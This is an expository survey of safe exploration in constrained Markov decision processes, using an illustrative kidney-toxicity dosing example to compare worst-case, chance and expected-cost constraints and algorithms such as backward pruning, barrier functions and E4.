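# Safe exploration in constrained Markov decision processes with structured state spaces

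## Constrained decision processes and admissible actions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, the program that makes the decisions, improves by trying actions and observing the results. A bad trial does little harm in a game or a simulator, but with a patient or a helicopter it can do lasting damage before the agent learns from it. Safe exploration means following a safety rule throughout this learning. The usual mathematical setting is the constrained Markov decision process (constrained MDP), a model of repeated decisions under chance, with a reward to maximise and a separate safety cost that must stay within a limit. Researchers differ over the form of the limit. Some require that failure be impossible, some cap its probability, and some cap the average amount of harm.

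### A treatment example

A doctor is treating a patient's infection with a drug that clears it but can harm the kidneys. Each day the doctor notes the patient's condition and picks a dose. The condition is the *state*: ill, strained (still ill, with the kidneys under strain), recovered, or failed (permanent kidney failure). The doses are the *actions*. The *transition probability* P(s′ | s, a) is the chance that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. The numbers below are illustrative.

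| State today | Action | State tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | Withhold | Recovered 10%, ill 90% |
| Ill | Low dose | Recovered 20%, ill 80% |
| Ill | High dose | Recovered 50%, strained 50% |
| Strained | Withhold | Ill 80%, failed 20% |
| Strained | Low or high dose | Ill 50%, failed 50% |

This is a Markov decision process because the probabilities of tomorrow's states depend only on today's state and action. The *reward* r is +10 for recovery and −1 for each day before the course ends. An *episode* is one course of treatment, which ends at recovery or failure. A *policy* π assigns each state either an action or a probability for each action. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

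Giving a low dose every day takes five days on average and always ends in recovery, for a total reward of 10 − 5 = 5. If the doctor instead gives the high dose on every ill day and withholds the drug on every strained day, the average course falls to two and a half days, but one patient in six ends in kidney failure. The expected total is about 5.83, so an agent that maximizes only expected reward chooses the high dose.

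The model becomes a constrained MDP when we add a safety cost c, here 1 when the kidneys fail and 0 otherwise, and a limit d on its expected total. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) gives the textbook form, which goes back to Eitan Altman's 1999 work. A policy is feasible if its expected total cost is at most d, and the agent seeks the highest reward among feasible policies. If d is 0.1, giving the high dose on every ill day is infeasible because its expected cost is 0.167. The best feasible policy is one high dose on the first day, no drug if strain follows, and low doses from then on. It leads to kidney failure in exactly 10% of courses and earns a reward of 5.5.

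That plan has to keep track of whether the high dose has been used. A policy without memory can match it only by randomising, with a high dose on each ill day with probability one third. Ordinary MDPs never need randomisation, because one deterministic policy is best from every starting state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post on the theory, gives a two-state example in which the best memoryless policy also depends on where episodes tend to begin. If 60% of episodes start in the state where reward and constraint conflict, the best policy takes the cautious action there one time in three. At 75%, it does so two times in three. The constraint is an average over all starts, so episodes with an easy start allow for violations in the others. The post also concedes that randomised decisions are hard to defend where someone must account for them, as is surely the case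 in a hospital.

### Why the constraint stays apart from the reward

Subtracting a fixed penalty λ for each failure and maximising r − λc would be simpler, but it does not work in the treatment example. For any λ below 5, the best policy gives the high dose on every ill day, which breaks the limit. Above 5, the best policy gives the low dose throughout, which keeps within the limit but earns half a point less reward than the limit allows. At exactly 5, all mixtures of the two policies tie, so the agent has no reason to pick one that fails in at most 10% of courses. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows more generally that the constrained solution is among the best policies for the ideal penalty, but so are many others, some of which violate the constraint.

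In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021) describe a problem that a deterministic agent cannot solve even when several policies tie for best. A robot must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions, and it passes through a central state to get from one to the other. A policy that chooses its action by a fair coin flip in every state meets both requirements. But for any fixed weighting of the rewards, at least one optimal policy is deterministic, and a deterministic policy always leaves the central state in the same direction, so the robot eventually stops visiting one of the regions.

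λ is also hard to choose, because the switch at 5 depends on the transition probabilities, which a learning agent does not know. If strained kidneys failed in 10% of cases instead of 20%, the switch would come at 15. A limit of one failure in ten courses means the same thing in both cases. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) states that choosing the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, compared the two approaches on a neural network that had to have at least half of its parameters at zero. A systematic search over penalties took seven full training runs, where a constrained method needs one. They also argue that constraints make developers more accountable, because anyone can check a stated limit and see when it is loosened, whereas lowering a penalty looks like routine tuning.

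Ramirez and colleagues accept penalties in some cases. A penalty may be the better tool when the quantity is a soft preference, and in convex problems the right coefficient makes the constrained solution a minimiser of the weighted sum. A separate criticism of constraints is that they only move the difficulty, since someone must still define harm. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei accept that a badly designed cost can produce an unsafe agent, but reply that agents can learn costs from human data just as they learn rewards. They also conjecture that a cost such as "do not strike a person" carries over between tasks better than a reward does. This seems plausible for medicine, where kidney failure is a harm whatever the doctor is treating.

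### Harmless today, inadmissible all the same

A high dose never causes kidney failure on the day the doctor gives it, so its safety cost that day is zero. But half the time it leads to the strained state, where every option, including withholding the dose, carries at least a 20% chance of failure. Once the patient is strained, no option can satisfy a rule that forbids any chance of failure.

A state is *viable* if some policy can keep satisfying the safety rule from that state on. An action is *admissible* in a state if the safety rule permits it once its later consequences are taken into account. Under the no-failure rule, the strained state is not viable, but the ill state is, because low doses never lead to failure. The high dose is therefore inadmissible. Under a 10% limit on the probability of failure over the whole course, one high dose is admissible on the first day. Planning a second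 high dose if the patient returns from the strained state to the ill state raises the total probability to 14%, so an action that is admissible the first time may be inadmissible when the patient is in the same state again.

An agent that checks only whether the next state is safe may enter a state from which it cannot recover. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, let the agent explore only where a return policy can bring it back with a chosen probability. In one of their grid worlds, the agent did not go east when return had to be certain, even though it could learn much more there, but it did once they relaxed the requirement. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes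 with Gaussian Processes* (2016) likewise restricts the agent to state-action pairs that it knows satisfy the constraint, and accounts for which states it can reach from each state.

Ray and colleagues consider the demand for reversibility flawed, because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. The treatment example bears them out. The patient does not go back from recovered to ill, so an agent that had to keep every state reachable would never cure anyone. Viability asks for less, only that a safe continuation exists. Once the viable states are known, the rest can be simple: Junges, Jansen and colleagues (2015), in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for MDPs*, first compute a broad set of safe strategies and then let the agent explore freely inside it. (How to compute such a set is a matter for the next section.)

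### Safe in the end, or safe all along

García and Fernández define safe reinforcement learning as covering constraints "during the learning and/or deployment processes". Meeting constraints during deployment is very different from meeting them during learning. Suppose an agent gives its first 600 patients the high dose on every ill day and then switches permanently to low doses. Its final policy causes no kidney failure, but about 100 of those 600 patients have already lost their kidneys.

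Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, state the stricter requirement that the policy πₙ must have an expected cost of at most d in every episode n, including the first, though its reward may fall short of the optimum in the meantime. *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions* (2022) also bounds each policy but exempts the initial one on the grounds that nothing is known about the environment beforehand, an exemption that in medicine would apply to a policy used on real patients.

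Adjusting the penalty during learning does not by itself keep the agent within the limit, because these methods typically raise λ after the agent has exceeded the limit and lower it when there is slack. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that their version satisfies the constraints with probability one, but only as a long-run average, so lower costs later can offset early violations. Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the average cost over the whole of training alongside the cost of the final policy, which is a fair way to compare algorithms but does not guarantee that any particular episode stays within the limit.

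### Chance and ignorance

"Safe" can also refer to two kinds of uncertainty, chance and ignorance. Even with the table of probabilities, the doctor cannot know whether this patient's kidneys will suffer strain, because that depends on chance. If the doctor doesn't have the table, they are also ignorant of how often strain occurs. More data reduces this ignorance but doesn't make chance outcomes predictable. "Worst case" and "with high probability" each have different meanings depending on which kind of uncertainty they describe.

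| | Chance (the model is known) | Ignorance (the model is unknown) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst case | The doctor refuses the high dose because strain followed by failure is possible. | The doctor knows only that the high dose causes strain in 30% to 70% of cases, and plans for 70%. |
| With high probability | The doctor gives one high dose, knowing that 90% of such courses end without kidney failure. | Trial data make the doctor 95% confident that the failure rate is below 10%. |

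García and Fernández therefore define the worst case separately for chance and for ignorance. Under the first definition, the agent considers the worst course of events that its policy could produce. Under the second, it considers the worst transition model in the *model set*, which contains the models still compatible with the data and the prior assumptions, and averages over chance within that model. Because of this averaging, a policy can be safe against the worst model and still harm some patients.

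The two kinds of "high probability" differ just as much. When the model is known, a 10% chance of failure means harm to about ten patients in every hundred. A 5% chance that the model is wrong is a 5% chance that the limit is wrong for every patient at once.

Published guarantees often combine these meanings. Wendl and colleagues limit the *average* cost over random noise under the *worst* model in a set, which they claim contains the true model with *high probability*, 1 − δ. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (2020) instead assumes a function that gives, for each state and action, a set containing every next state with a probability above zero (the true *support*). If the set does contain the full support, avoiding failure throughout it protects against both chance and ignorance of the true model.

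### The three rules

Let F be the set of failure states, sₜ and aₜ the state and action at step t, and 𝓜 the model set. The worst-case rule requires

Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t | π, M) = 0 for every model M in 𝓜.

The chance constraint, here for the whole course, requires

Pr(sₜ ∈ F for some t | π) ≤ δ.

The expected-cost constraint requires

E[Σₜ c(sₜ, aₜ) | π] ≤ d.

When the model is known, 𝓜 has one member and the worst-case rule becomes an *almost-sure constraint*, which holds with probability one. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) count seven common formulations, most of them variants of these. One is the *step-wise constraint*, which limits the cost at every step and which they associate with medical treatment and planetary exploration. A chance constraint can also apply to each step separately. *Probabilistic Constraint for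 Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) instead applies it to the whole course, requiring the state to stay in the safe set at all times with high probability. A single problem can combine these forms, as in the treatment planner that Kushwaha and colleagues describe, which has a maximum dose at every step and a cap δ on the risk of death.

In the treatment example, the best policy under the worst-case rule is to give low doses, for a reward of 5. The other two rules, with δ and d both set to 0.1, allow the single high dose, which raises the reward to 5.5. These two rules agree here because kidney failure can happen only once in a course of treatment, but they may differ in other problems.

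### Why an agent needs prior knowledge

So far we have assumed that the agent can tell where each action leads. Without the table, it knows only the names of the three actions. It has no data to rule out, for any given action, a model in which that action destroys the kidneys at once. The worst-case rule therefore forbids every action, including withholding the drug, and whichever one the agent tries may be fatal. García and Fernández similarly conclude that, in high-risk environments, an agent without outside knowledge has to visit a bad state before it can label it as bad.

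Outside knowledge may be a safe default action, such as withholding a drug that the patient can go without for a day. Wendl and colleagues instead start from a cautious, safe policy, and their agent falls back on it whenever the predicted cost comes too close to the limit. Such knowledge keeps the agent safe but gives it little information about states it has not visited. To infer more about them, it needs *structure* in the state space, some relation between states that lets evidence about one count as evidence about another.

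Distance is the most familiar kind of structure. If a toxicity score is 0.2 at 10 mg and cannot rise by more than 0.05 per milligram, the agent knows that it is at most 0.3 at 12 mg before anyone takes that dose. An ordering allows similar inferences without a measure of distance. If a dose is safe for a patient with weak kidneys, and stronger kidneys never make it more dangerous, it is also safe for an otherwise identical patient with stronger kidneys. A factored state space splits the state into parts such as kidney function and blood pressure. Each part depends on only a few others, so what the agent learns about one part holds across many combinations of the rest. With shared features, a common formula determines risk from a few measured quantities such as age and weight, so data from each patient help estimate the risk for all patients.

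Structure is also an assumption, and the guarantee can fail if that assumption is wrong. Wendl and colleagues' proof, for example, requires known bounds on how fast the dynamics, reward and cost can change between nearby states. If toxicity jumps at 11 mg, the bound of 0.3 is false, and no number of measurements at 10 mg would reveal the error.

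## The case for ruling out every possible failure

### Harms without a price

Under the worst-case rule, no gain can justify a risk of failure, however large the gain or small the risk. No finite penalty has this effect. In the treatment example, the agent gives up the high dose once the penalty for kidney failure exceeds 5, but that threshold depends on how the designer has valued everything else. If each day of illness counted for −10 instead of −1, the threshold would rise to 140, even though kidney failure itself would be no different. Anyone who believes that no number of days of illness is as bad as kidney failure needs a rule that never trades one against the other.

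An average also doesn't show who is harmed. Some patients recover sooner on the high dose, while others lose their kidneys. *Assured RL* (Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada, 2020) describes limits on expected cost as easy to work with but unsatisfactory where safety is critical.

There is also a practical argument. In *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021) argue that it is easier to learn whether an action can ever cause a failure than to learn which action is best, because the first question has a yes-or-no answer. They begin with a problem that has options but no states. Suppose a hospital has several drugs, some of which cause a dangerous reaction. If the hospital tolerates no reactions, it discards a drug after a single one and never discards a harmless drug by mistake. A drug that harms 10% of patients is given to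 ten patients on average before it is discarded.

If the hospital instead tolerates a reaction rate of up to 10%, one reaction doesn't prove that a drug is bad, so the hospital needs a statistical test. Castellano and colleagues bound the average length of such a test by 1 + log(1/α)/kl, where α is the chance of discarding a good drug and kl (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far apart the two rates being compared are. For a test that separates drugs with reaction rates above 10% from those with rates below 5%, with α at 5%, the bound is about 146 patients for each bad drug.

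### Backward pruning

When the possible outcomes of every action are known, a short procedure finds all the admissible actions. It first deletes every action that can immediately cause a failure. It then deletes every state that has no actions left and treats entering that state as a failure. It repeats both steps until a round deletes nothing.

The table below adds two states, improving and severe, to the treatment example. It lists the possible next states without their probabilities, because the procedure does not use probabilities. An ill patient who gets no drug may now become severely ill, and a severe infection can itself strain the kidneys. Recovery and kidney failure end the course.

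| State today | Withhold | Low dose | High dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | Ill, severe | Ill, improving | Improving, strained |
| Improving | Improving, recovered | Improving, recovered | Recovered, strained |
| Severe | Severe, strained | Severe, strained | Improving, strained |
| Strained | Ill, failed | Ill, failed | Ill, failed |

The first round deletes all three actions in the strained state, because each can cause kidney failure the next day, and deletes the state with them. The second round deletes every action that can lead to strain. These are the high dose for ill and improving patients and all three actions in the severe state, so that state is deleted too. The third round deletes withholding the drug from an ill patient, because that can lead to the severe state. The fourth round deletes nothing. Three of the twelve state-action pairs remain: the low dose for an ill patient,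 the low dose for an improving patient, and no drug for an improving patient.

Checking only one day ahead would have deleted three pairs and left nine, six of which are inadmissible. One of those six is withholding the drug from an ill patient, which looks like the most cautious entry in the table and was harmless in the smaller model.

The procedure must end, because every round but the last deletes at least one state-action pair. Each remaining action leads only to recovery or to a remaining state, and each remaining state still has an action, so an agent that takes only remaining actions never fails. Every deleted action leaves some chance of failure whatever the agent does next, so the remaining actions are exactly the admissible ones. A dose that kept the patient ill forever would still be admissible, so the agent must rely on the reward to choose a better one.

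The result depends only on whether failure is possible, so it would be the same if strained kidneys failed in one case in a million instead of one in five. This is an advantage for a doctor who distrusts the estimated probabilities, but a drawback for a patient who badly needs the high dose.

### The barrier function

Castellano and colleagues express the same idea as a value function, which an agent can learn from data. A damage signal D equals 1 when a step causes a failure and 0 otherwise, so log(1 − D) is 0 after a safe step and minus infinity after a failure. The *barrier function* adds up these terms over the whole course under the best available policy:

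B\*(s, a) = max over π of E[Σₜ log(1 − Dₜ₊₁) | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, π].

B\*(s, a) takes only two values. It is 0 if, after action a in state s, some policy can avoid ever causing a failure, and minus infinity if every policy carries some chance of causing one.

A Bellman equation splits such a long-run value into the first step and everything after it. For the barrier function it is

B\*(s, a) = E[log(1 − D) + max over a′ of B\*(s′, a′)],

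where s′ is the next state. The first term marks actions that can cause failure at once, and the second marks actions that can lead to a state where even the best choice has the value minus infinity. These are the two deletions of backward pruning. An average that gives any weight at all to minus infinity is itself minus infinity, so the expectation here works as a worst case over the support. The high dose for an ill patient gets minus infinity whether strain follows half the time or once in a thousand courses.

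The equation can have more than one solution. In the treatment model, giving every pair the value minus infinity also satisfies it. Each surviving action can leave the patient in the same state for another day, so once that state has the value minus infinity, the equation keeps it there. The correct solution is the largest one, which an agent reaches by starting with every action allowed, as pruning does.

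The barrier function does not depend on reward. *Assured RL* shows that the value of a policy is the sum of an ordinary reward term and a barrier term, so a hospital that changes how much weight it gives to a day of illness does not have to relearn which actions are dangerous. For harms that are serious but tolerable, Castellano and colleagues allow up to M failures in any one course. They add the number of failures still allowed to the state, which turns the problem back into one where no failures are permitted.

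The barrier function cannot be used to choose between actions once a patient is in a deleted state. For a strained patient, the risk of kidney failure is 20% if the drug is withheld and 50% if a dose is given, yet both actions have a value of minus infinity.

### Learning the barrier by trial

The learning algorithm starts with B = 0 for every pair, so it presumes every action safe. At each step it draws a pair at random from those still at 0, observes one transition from it, and updates

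B(s, a) ← B(s, a) + log(1 − d) + max over a′ of B(s′, a′),

where d is the damage it observed. One failure is enough to rule out a pair for good, and so is one arrival in a state where the algorithm has already ruled out every action.

Suppose the agent gives an ill patient the high dose and strain follows. The agent learns nothing from this at first, because it does not yet know that strain is dangerous. Another case of strain counts as evidence against the high dose only after each of the three actions in the strained state has caused a failure, so the agent learns about danger one layer of states at a time, working backwards from failure.

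If T is the number of samples until the algorithm has found every unsafe pair, then

E[T] ≤ (L + 1) · (|S||A| / ρ) · log(|S||A| + 1).

|S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, log is the natural logarithm, and ρ is a lower bound on all transition probabilities that are not zero. L, the lag, counts the layers of unsafe states. In the treatment model the strained state forms the first layer and the severe state the second, so L is 2. With 50 states, 4 actions, L = 3 and ρ = 0.1, the bound is 4 × 2,000 × 5.3, or about 42,000 samples. To be 95% sure of having found every unsafe pair, rather than to find them all in that time on average, the agent needs about four times as many. Castellano and colleagues admit that the bound is loose, because it treats every dangerous outcome as if it were as rare as ρ.

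The number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal policy grows with |S||A| / ((1 − γ)³ε²), where γ is the discount factor, which sets how much later rewards count, and ε is the shortfall in reward that the designer will accept. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this is 100,000 samples for each state-action pair, compared with 40 for the safety question. But the 40 comes from (L + 1)/ρ, where ρ is the probability of the rarest dangerous outcome. If ρ is one in 100,000, the 40 becomes 400,000. So the claim that safety is easier to learn than optimality seems right for common failures but doubtful for very rare ones.

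The bound also assumes that the agent can sample any state-action pair on request. A simulator allows this, but a hospital cannot put a patient into the strained state to test a low dose. The algorithm also has to cause failures to learn from them. Castellano and colleagues call unsafe events during training "unavoidable" for a method without a prior model, and guarantee instead that the expected number of trials with unsafe pairs is finite. The algorithm never repeats a pair after it fails, so each pair can cause at most one failure, and the larger example can have at most 200 failures, not 42,000. In the treatment model, exactly three patients lose their kidneys. That is far better than an agent that never stops experimenting, but the exploration is still not safe, because the agent follows the rule only after it has finished learning.

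Castellano and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle or the walls. The robot first learned the barrier in two million practice episodes. A standard agent and one restricted by this barrier then learned the route. After 20,000 episodes, the restricted agent reached the goal in all 100 test runs and the standard agent in 49. This comparison favors the barrier because the 20,000 episodes don't include the two million used to learn it. A fairer reading is that learning the barrier is worthwhile when it can be reused for many tasks in the same environment.

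### The worst case over models

An agent that must not cause even one failure has to start with a set of possible models and guard against whatever those models allow. Bossens and Bishop (2021) build an algorithm on this principle in *Explicit Explore, Exploit, or Escape (E^4)*. The algorithm treats a state as known once the agent has tried every action there often enough to estimate the outcomes accurately, and as unknown until then. It needs some known states to begin with.

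In known states, the agent follows a nearly optimal policy if it has one, and otherwise a policy that seeks out unknown states. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least there. Before each step, it calculates the worst-case cost of returning to the known states, assuming that every step has the maximum cost and that the transitions are the worst in the model set. When that cost would exceed the remaining budget, the agent switches to an escape policy and goes back. In an example from Bossens and Bishop, the agent has a budget of 17.53 left and each step costs at most 1. Because later costs are slightly discounted, the budget covers 21 steps. The return may take three, so the agent can explore for 18.

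E4 provably finds a nearly optimal policy and, with high probability, keeps to the cost limit throughout learning. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in the number of states and the problem's other parameters, which counts as efficient in theory, but in practice the polynomial is enormous. The number of visits needed before a state counts as known grows with the fourth power of the product of the number of states, the planning horizon and the largest possible total cost. For 50 states and the horizon and discount in the paper's example, the formula gives more than 10²² visits.

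E4 limits the *average* discounted cost under the worst model the agent has not ruled out, so individual runs can still exceed the limit by chance. It also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other in a limited number of steps on average. No policy leads back from absorbing failures such as death or permanent kidney failure, so the guarantee does not extend to problems that include them, which are the ones that make the worst-case rule attractive.

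Yang, Zheng and Li (2026), in *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration*, apply the worst case to every step instead of an average. Their model set lists several possible next states for each state-action pair. They assume that the true environment is deterministic, so each pair really has only one next state, and that the list always includes it. Backward pruning then works as before, with the lists in place of the support. To carry it out they solve

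G(s, a) = c(s) + (1 − c(s)) · γ · max over s′ of min over a′ of G(s′, a′),

where c(s) is 1 if state s breaks the safety constraint and 0 if it does not, γ lies between 0 and 1, and s′ ranges over the listed next states. If the best policy can be sure of avoiding a violation for ever, G is 0. If the worst case brings a violation after N steps, G is γ to the power N. The pairs with G = 0 form the certified safe set, which Yang and colleagues call the feasible zone. Thanks to the discount factor this equation has only one solution, unlike the one for the barrier function. G also separates near dangers from distant ones, although it measures how soon a failure could come and not how likely it is.

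The agent explores the zone freely and learns the true next state of every pair in it. A limit on how much outcomes can differ between similar pairs then lets the agent rule out some possible next states for pairs just outside the zone. With fewer possibilities left, more pairs survive pruning, so the zone grows and the agent explores the new part. The process stops when the zone and the model set no longer change, which Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium. They prove that the zone never shrinks during this process, and that it can grow only if data from inside it narrow the model outside it. A strictly safe agent therefore needs structure in the state space to expand its zone.

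In three simulated control tasks, the agent never broke the constraint. Its final zone covered all of the true safe set for a simple moving mass, 96% for a unicycle steering round an obstacle and 52% for a pendulum. These results depended heavily on prior knowledge. For the moving mass, the true limit on how fast outcomes change is 1.73. The agent still found the whole safe set when it assumed a limit of 1.90, but got stuck at about 1% when it assumed 2.00. It found only 0.04% when it began with exact knowledge of a single state-action pair instead of a small neighbourhood. Assuming a limit below 1.73 would have been worse, because the agent could then have ruled out the true outcome and lost the safety guarantee. The designer therefore had a narrow range of limits to choose from in this task.

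### Outcomes that no trial has shown

The main objection to the worst-case rule is that no finite number of clean trials can show that an outcome is impossible. Suppose 29 patients have taken a drug and none has lost a kidney. If the drug destroys the kidneys with probability p, the chance of such a run is (1 − p)²⁹. For p = 0.1 this is 4.7%. So if the doctor knows that whatever can happen at all happens at least 10% of the time, 29 clean trials exclude kidney failure at 95% confidence. (With 28 the chance is 5.2%, just too high.)

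Without that knowledge, p might be one in a thousand, in which case all 29 patients would come through unharmed 97% of the time. More trials lower the largest p that fits the data but never bring it to zero. After 1,000 trials without a failure, a failure rate of 0.3% is still consistent with the data.

Even a known lower bound helps only if it is fairly high. With ρ = 0.001, the agent needs 2,995 trials instead of 29. The number also grows with the size of the problem, because the agent has to be right about every pair. For 200 pairs and ρ = 0.1, it takes 79 clean trials of each pair, or 15,800 in all, to have 95% confidence in the whole set. The barrier algorithm can run without a value for ρ, but then nobody can tell when it has found the last unsafe pair.

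Statistical model sets have the same problem. Bossens and Bishop suggest, as one option, a set that contains every model within some distance of the observed frequencies. However small the distance, the set includes models that give a small probability to kidney failure. An agent that combined such a set with the no-failure rule would have to reject every action, including those that had gone well a million times. A limit on average cost, which E4 uses, can tolerate that small probability.

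Supporters of the rule can reply that the evidence that a failure is impossible is meant to come from physical knowledge, not from counting trials. For example, a robot that moves at half a metre per second cannot travel more than 25 centimetres in half a second. For machines, Yang and colleagues propose building the model set from such knowledge, including plausible ranges of mass and friction. They also point out that the set need not be exactly right, because the agent stays safe if the set omits the true next state but contains another that is at least as dangerous. Where physical knowledge is lacking, they use statistical models that cover the truth with high probability, and the guarantee of no failure then holds only with that probability.

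This reply is more convincing for robots than for patients. Physiology seems to offer fewer hard limits than mechanics, and a drug can have a rare effect that no known mechanism predicts. A doctor who has only the 29 failure-free trials can still conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 10%, without assuming anything about ρ. This claim is weaker than the worst-case rule requires, but trials can support it.

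## The case for limiting the probability of failure

### Where every option carries risk

Suppose a doctor first meets a patient whose kidneys are already strained. Withholding the drug today carries a 20% risk of kidney failure, and giving either dose today carries a 50% risk. The worst-case rule forbids every option because each could lead to kidney failure, but the doctor must still choose one. A 20% limit on the probability of failure permits withholding the drug today and giving low doses later, but rules out giving any dose today.

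In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel argue that most real systems resemble the strained patient. There is nearly always a tiny chance that an unlucky run of events will break the system, so an agent that must be certain of avoiding failure can do little or nothing.

People can also debate and check a stated probability. A patient might accept a 5% risk of kidney failure for a faster cure but refuse a 10% risk. If a hospital promises a risk of at most 10% and 20 of its first 100 patients have kidney failure, the promise is almost certainly false, because a true rate of 10% would produce 20 or more failures in only about one in 500 groups of that size.

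### One step or the whole course

A per-step chance constraint limits the probability of failure at each step separately:

Pr(sₜ ∈ F | π) ≤ δ for every t.

The whole-course constraint instead limits the probability that any failure occurs during the course. Small risks at each step can add up to a large risk over the whole course. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of failure, the chance of completing them all without failure is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%, so about 39% of courses end in failure. Keeping the risk for the whole course to 1% would require limiting the risk at each step to about 0.02%.

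In the treatment example, a per-step limit of 10% allows the high dose on every ill day. Calculated from the start of treatment, the chance of kidney failure is 10% on the third day, 4% on the fifth and 1.6% on the seventh. No single day exceeds the limit, but over the whole course one patient in six has kidney failure.

The whole-course limit is usually the one that matters to a patient, but it is harder to compute with. Wachi and colleagues note that most methods do not solve the whole-course problem directly. Some instead limit the sum of the risks at each step, which is never less than the total risk.

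A whole-course limit also needs a course that ends, since a machine that runs the same small risk at every step forever will eventually fail. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Stochastic Stopping Time* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2024) therefore limits the probability of reaching a forbidden state before a goal state. Its algorithm learns without a model and stays within the limit with high confidence. It can explore freely in states where no action leads directly to failure. In other states it uses a cautious baseline policy, which relies on actions that cannot cause failure at the next step. The strained state has no such action, so the method seems to suit problems where the agent can still back away at the last moment.

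When the limit applies to the probability of failure over a whole course, the best policy is a mixture of two deterministic ones and keeps track of whether the course has been safe so far, as Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) show in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*. After a failure, the limit gives the agent no reason to avoid further failures in that course. Schmid and colleagues call such policies "controversial" for many applications.

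*Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) points out that a controller may even lower its expected cost by failing on purpose. In its example, one action has cost 0 and always fails, while the other has cost 1 and succeeds half the time. If only a quarter of runs have to be safe, the plan with the lowest expected cost deliberately fails in half of all runs. The paper proposes counting costs only over safe runs, which makes the problem harder to solve because the objective then depends on the whole history.

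The treatment example would have the same flaw if recovery were slower. Suppose low doses took an average of 20 days to clear the infection, giving an expected total of −10. For a strained patient, withholding the drug would then be worth −9 and giving a low dose −6. The low dose would have the higher value because kidney failure ends the daily penalty for illness, so the agent would choose this riskier option as often as the limit allowed.

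A limit over the whole course can also apply to the total amount of harm instead of a single event. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) requires the total discounted cost to stay below a ceiling with probability at least 1 − δ, and likewise lets the policy depend on the course so far.

### Exploring where return is likely

Moldovan and Abbeel's agent does not know the transition probabilities. It starts with a *belief*, a probability distribution over possible models, and updates it after every observation. An exploration policy counts as safe if, when someone recalls the agent at a random time T, a return policy can bring it home with probability at least 1 − δ. In symbols, there must be a single return policy πᵣ such that

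E over M of E[Pr(reach home from s_T | πᵣ, M) | πₒ, M] ≥ 1 − δ,

where M is a model drawn from the belief and πₒ is the exploration policy. This average covers both chance and ignorance.

Two simpler definitions fail. One requires only that a way home exist in every model. Suppose the way home is on the left in half of the models and on the right in the other half, and a wrong turn is fatal. The agent then knows that a way home exists but has only a 50% chance of finding it.

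The other definition replaces the belief with its average model. Suppose a gate on the way home either always opens or never does, and the agent believes there is an 80% chance that it always opens. In the average model, each push opens the gate with probability 80%, so an agent that keeps pushing is sure to get through eventually. Under the original belief, there is a 20% chance that the gate never opens and the agent stays outside for good.

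Deciding whether any safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every large case in a reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel prove this by turning a standard logic puzzle into a map. The way home leads through a row of stages with three doors each, and each door opens only if a particular yes-or-no statement is true. The same statement can control doors in several stages. The agent can therefore get home only if some combination of answers opens at least one door in every stage, and finding such a combination is the original puzzle.

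They therefore solve an easier problem with a stricter constraint. The agent plans with the average model but pays a penalty for every uncertain transition:

σ(s, a) = Σ over s′ of E[min(0, P(s′ | s, a) − p̄(s′ | s, a))],

where P is the unknown transition probability and p̄ is its average under the belief. They prove that the result never exceeds the true chance of return. For the gate, σ is −0.32. The agent needs 1.25 pushes on average, so the penalties add up to 0.4 and the estimated chance of return is 60%, compared with a true chance of 80%.

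The calculation has two steps:

1. The agent finds the best return policy by solving an ordinary MDP, with a reward of 1 for getting home and the penalty σ along the way. The solution gives each state s a value v(s), which is a lower bound on the chance of return from there.
2. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest exploration bonus, a reward for visiting poorly known places, among those that satisfy

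E[Σₜ γᵗ((1 − γ)v(sₜ) + γσ(sₜ, aₜ))] ≥ 1 − δ,

where 1 − γ is the chance of a recall at each step. This second problem is a constrained MDP, and linear programming solves both steps efficiently. The solution often randomises, which made the agent wander about, so Moldovan and Abbeel have it take the safest of the actions that the policy proposes. It then updates its belief and plans again.

The published algorithm redefines home as the agent's current position each time it plans. The limit δ therefore applies to each plan and not to the whole expedition, so the risks of successive plans can add up as they do under a per-step constraint.

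### Grid worlds and Martian terrain

In the grid worlds, each square has a height from 1 to 5. The agent can drop down any cliff but can climb only one level at a time, and it sees only the heights of neighbouring squares. An ordinary explorer got stuck in places it could not climb out of before it had seen the whole map, while the safe explorer saw all of it. On random maps, the safety constraint increased the share of the map that the agent explored, because an agent stuck in a pit learns nothing more.

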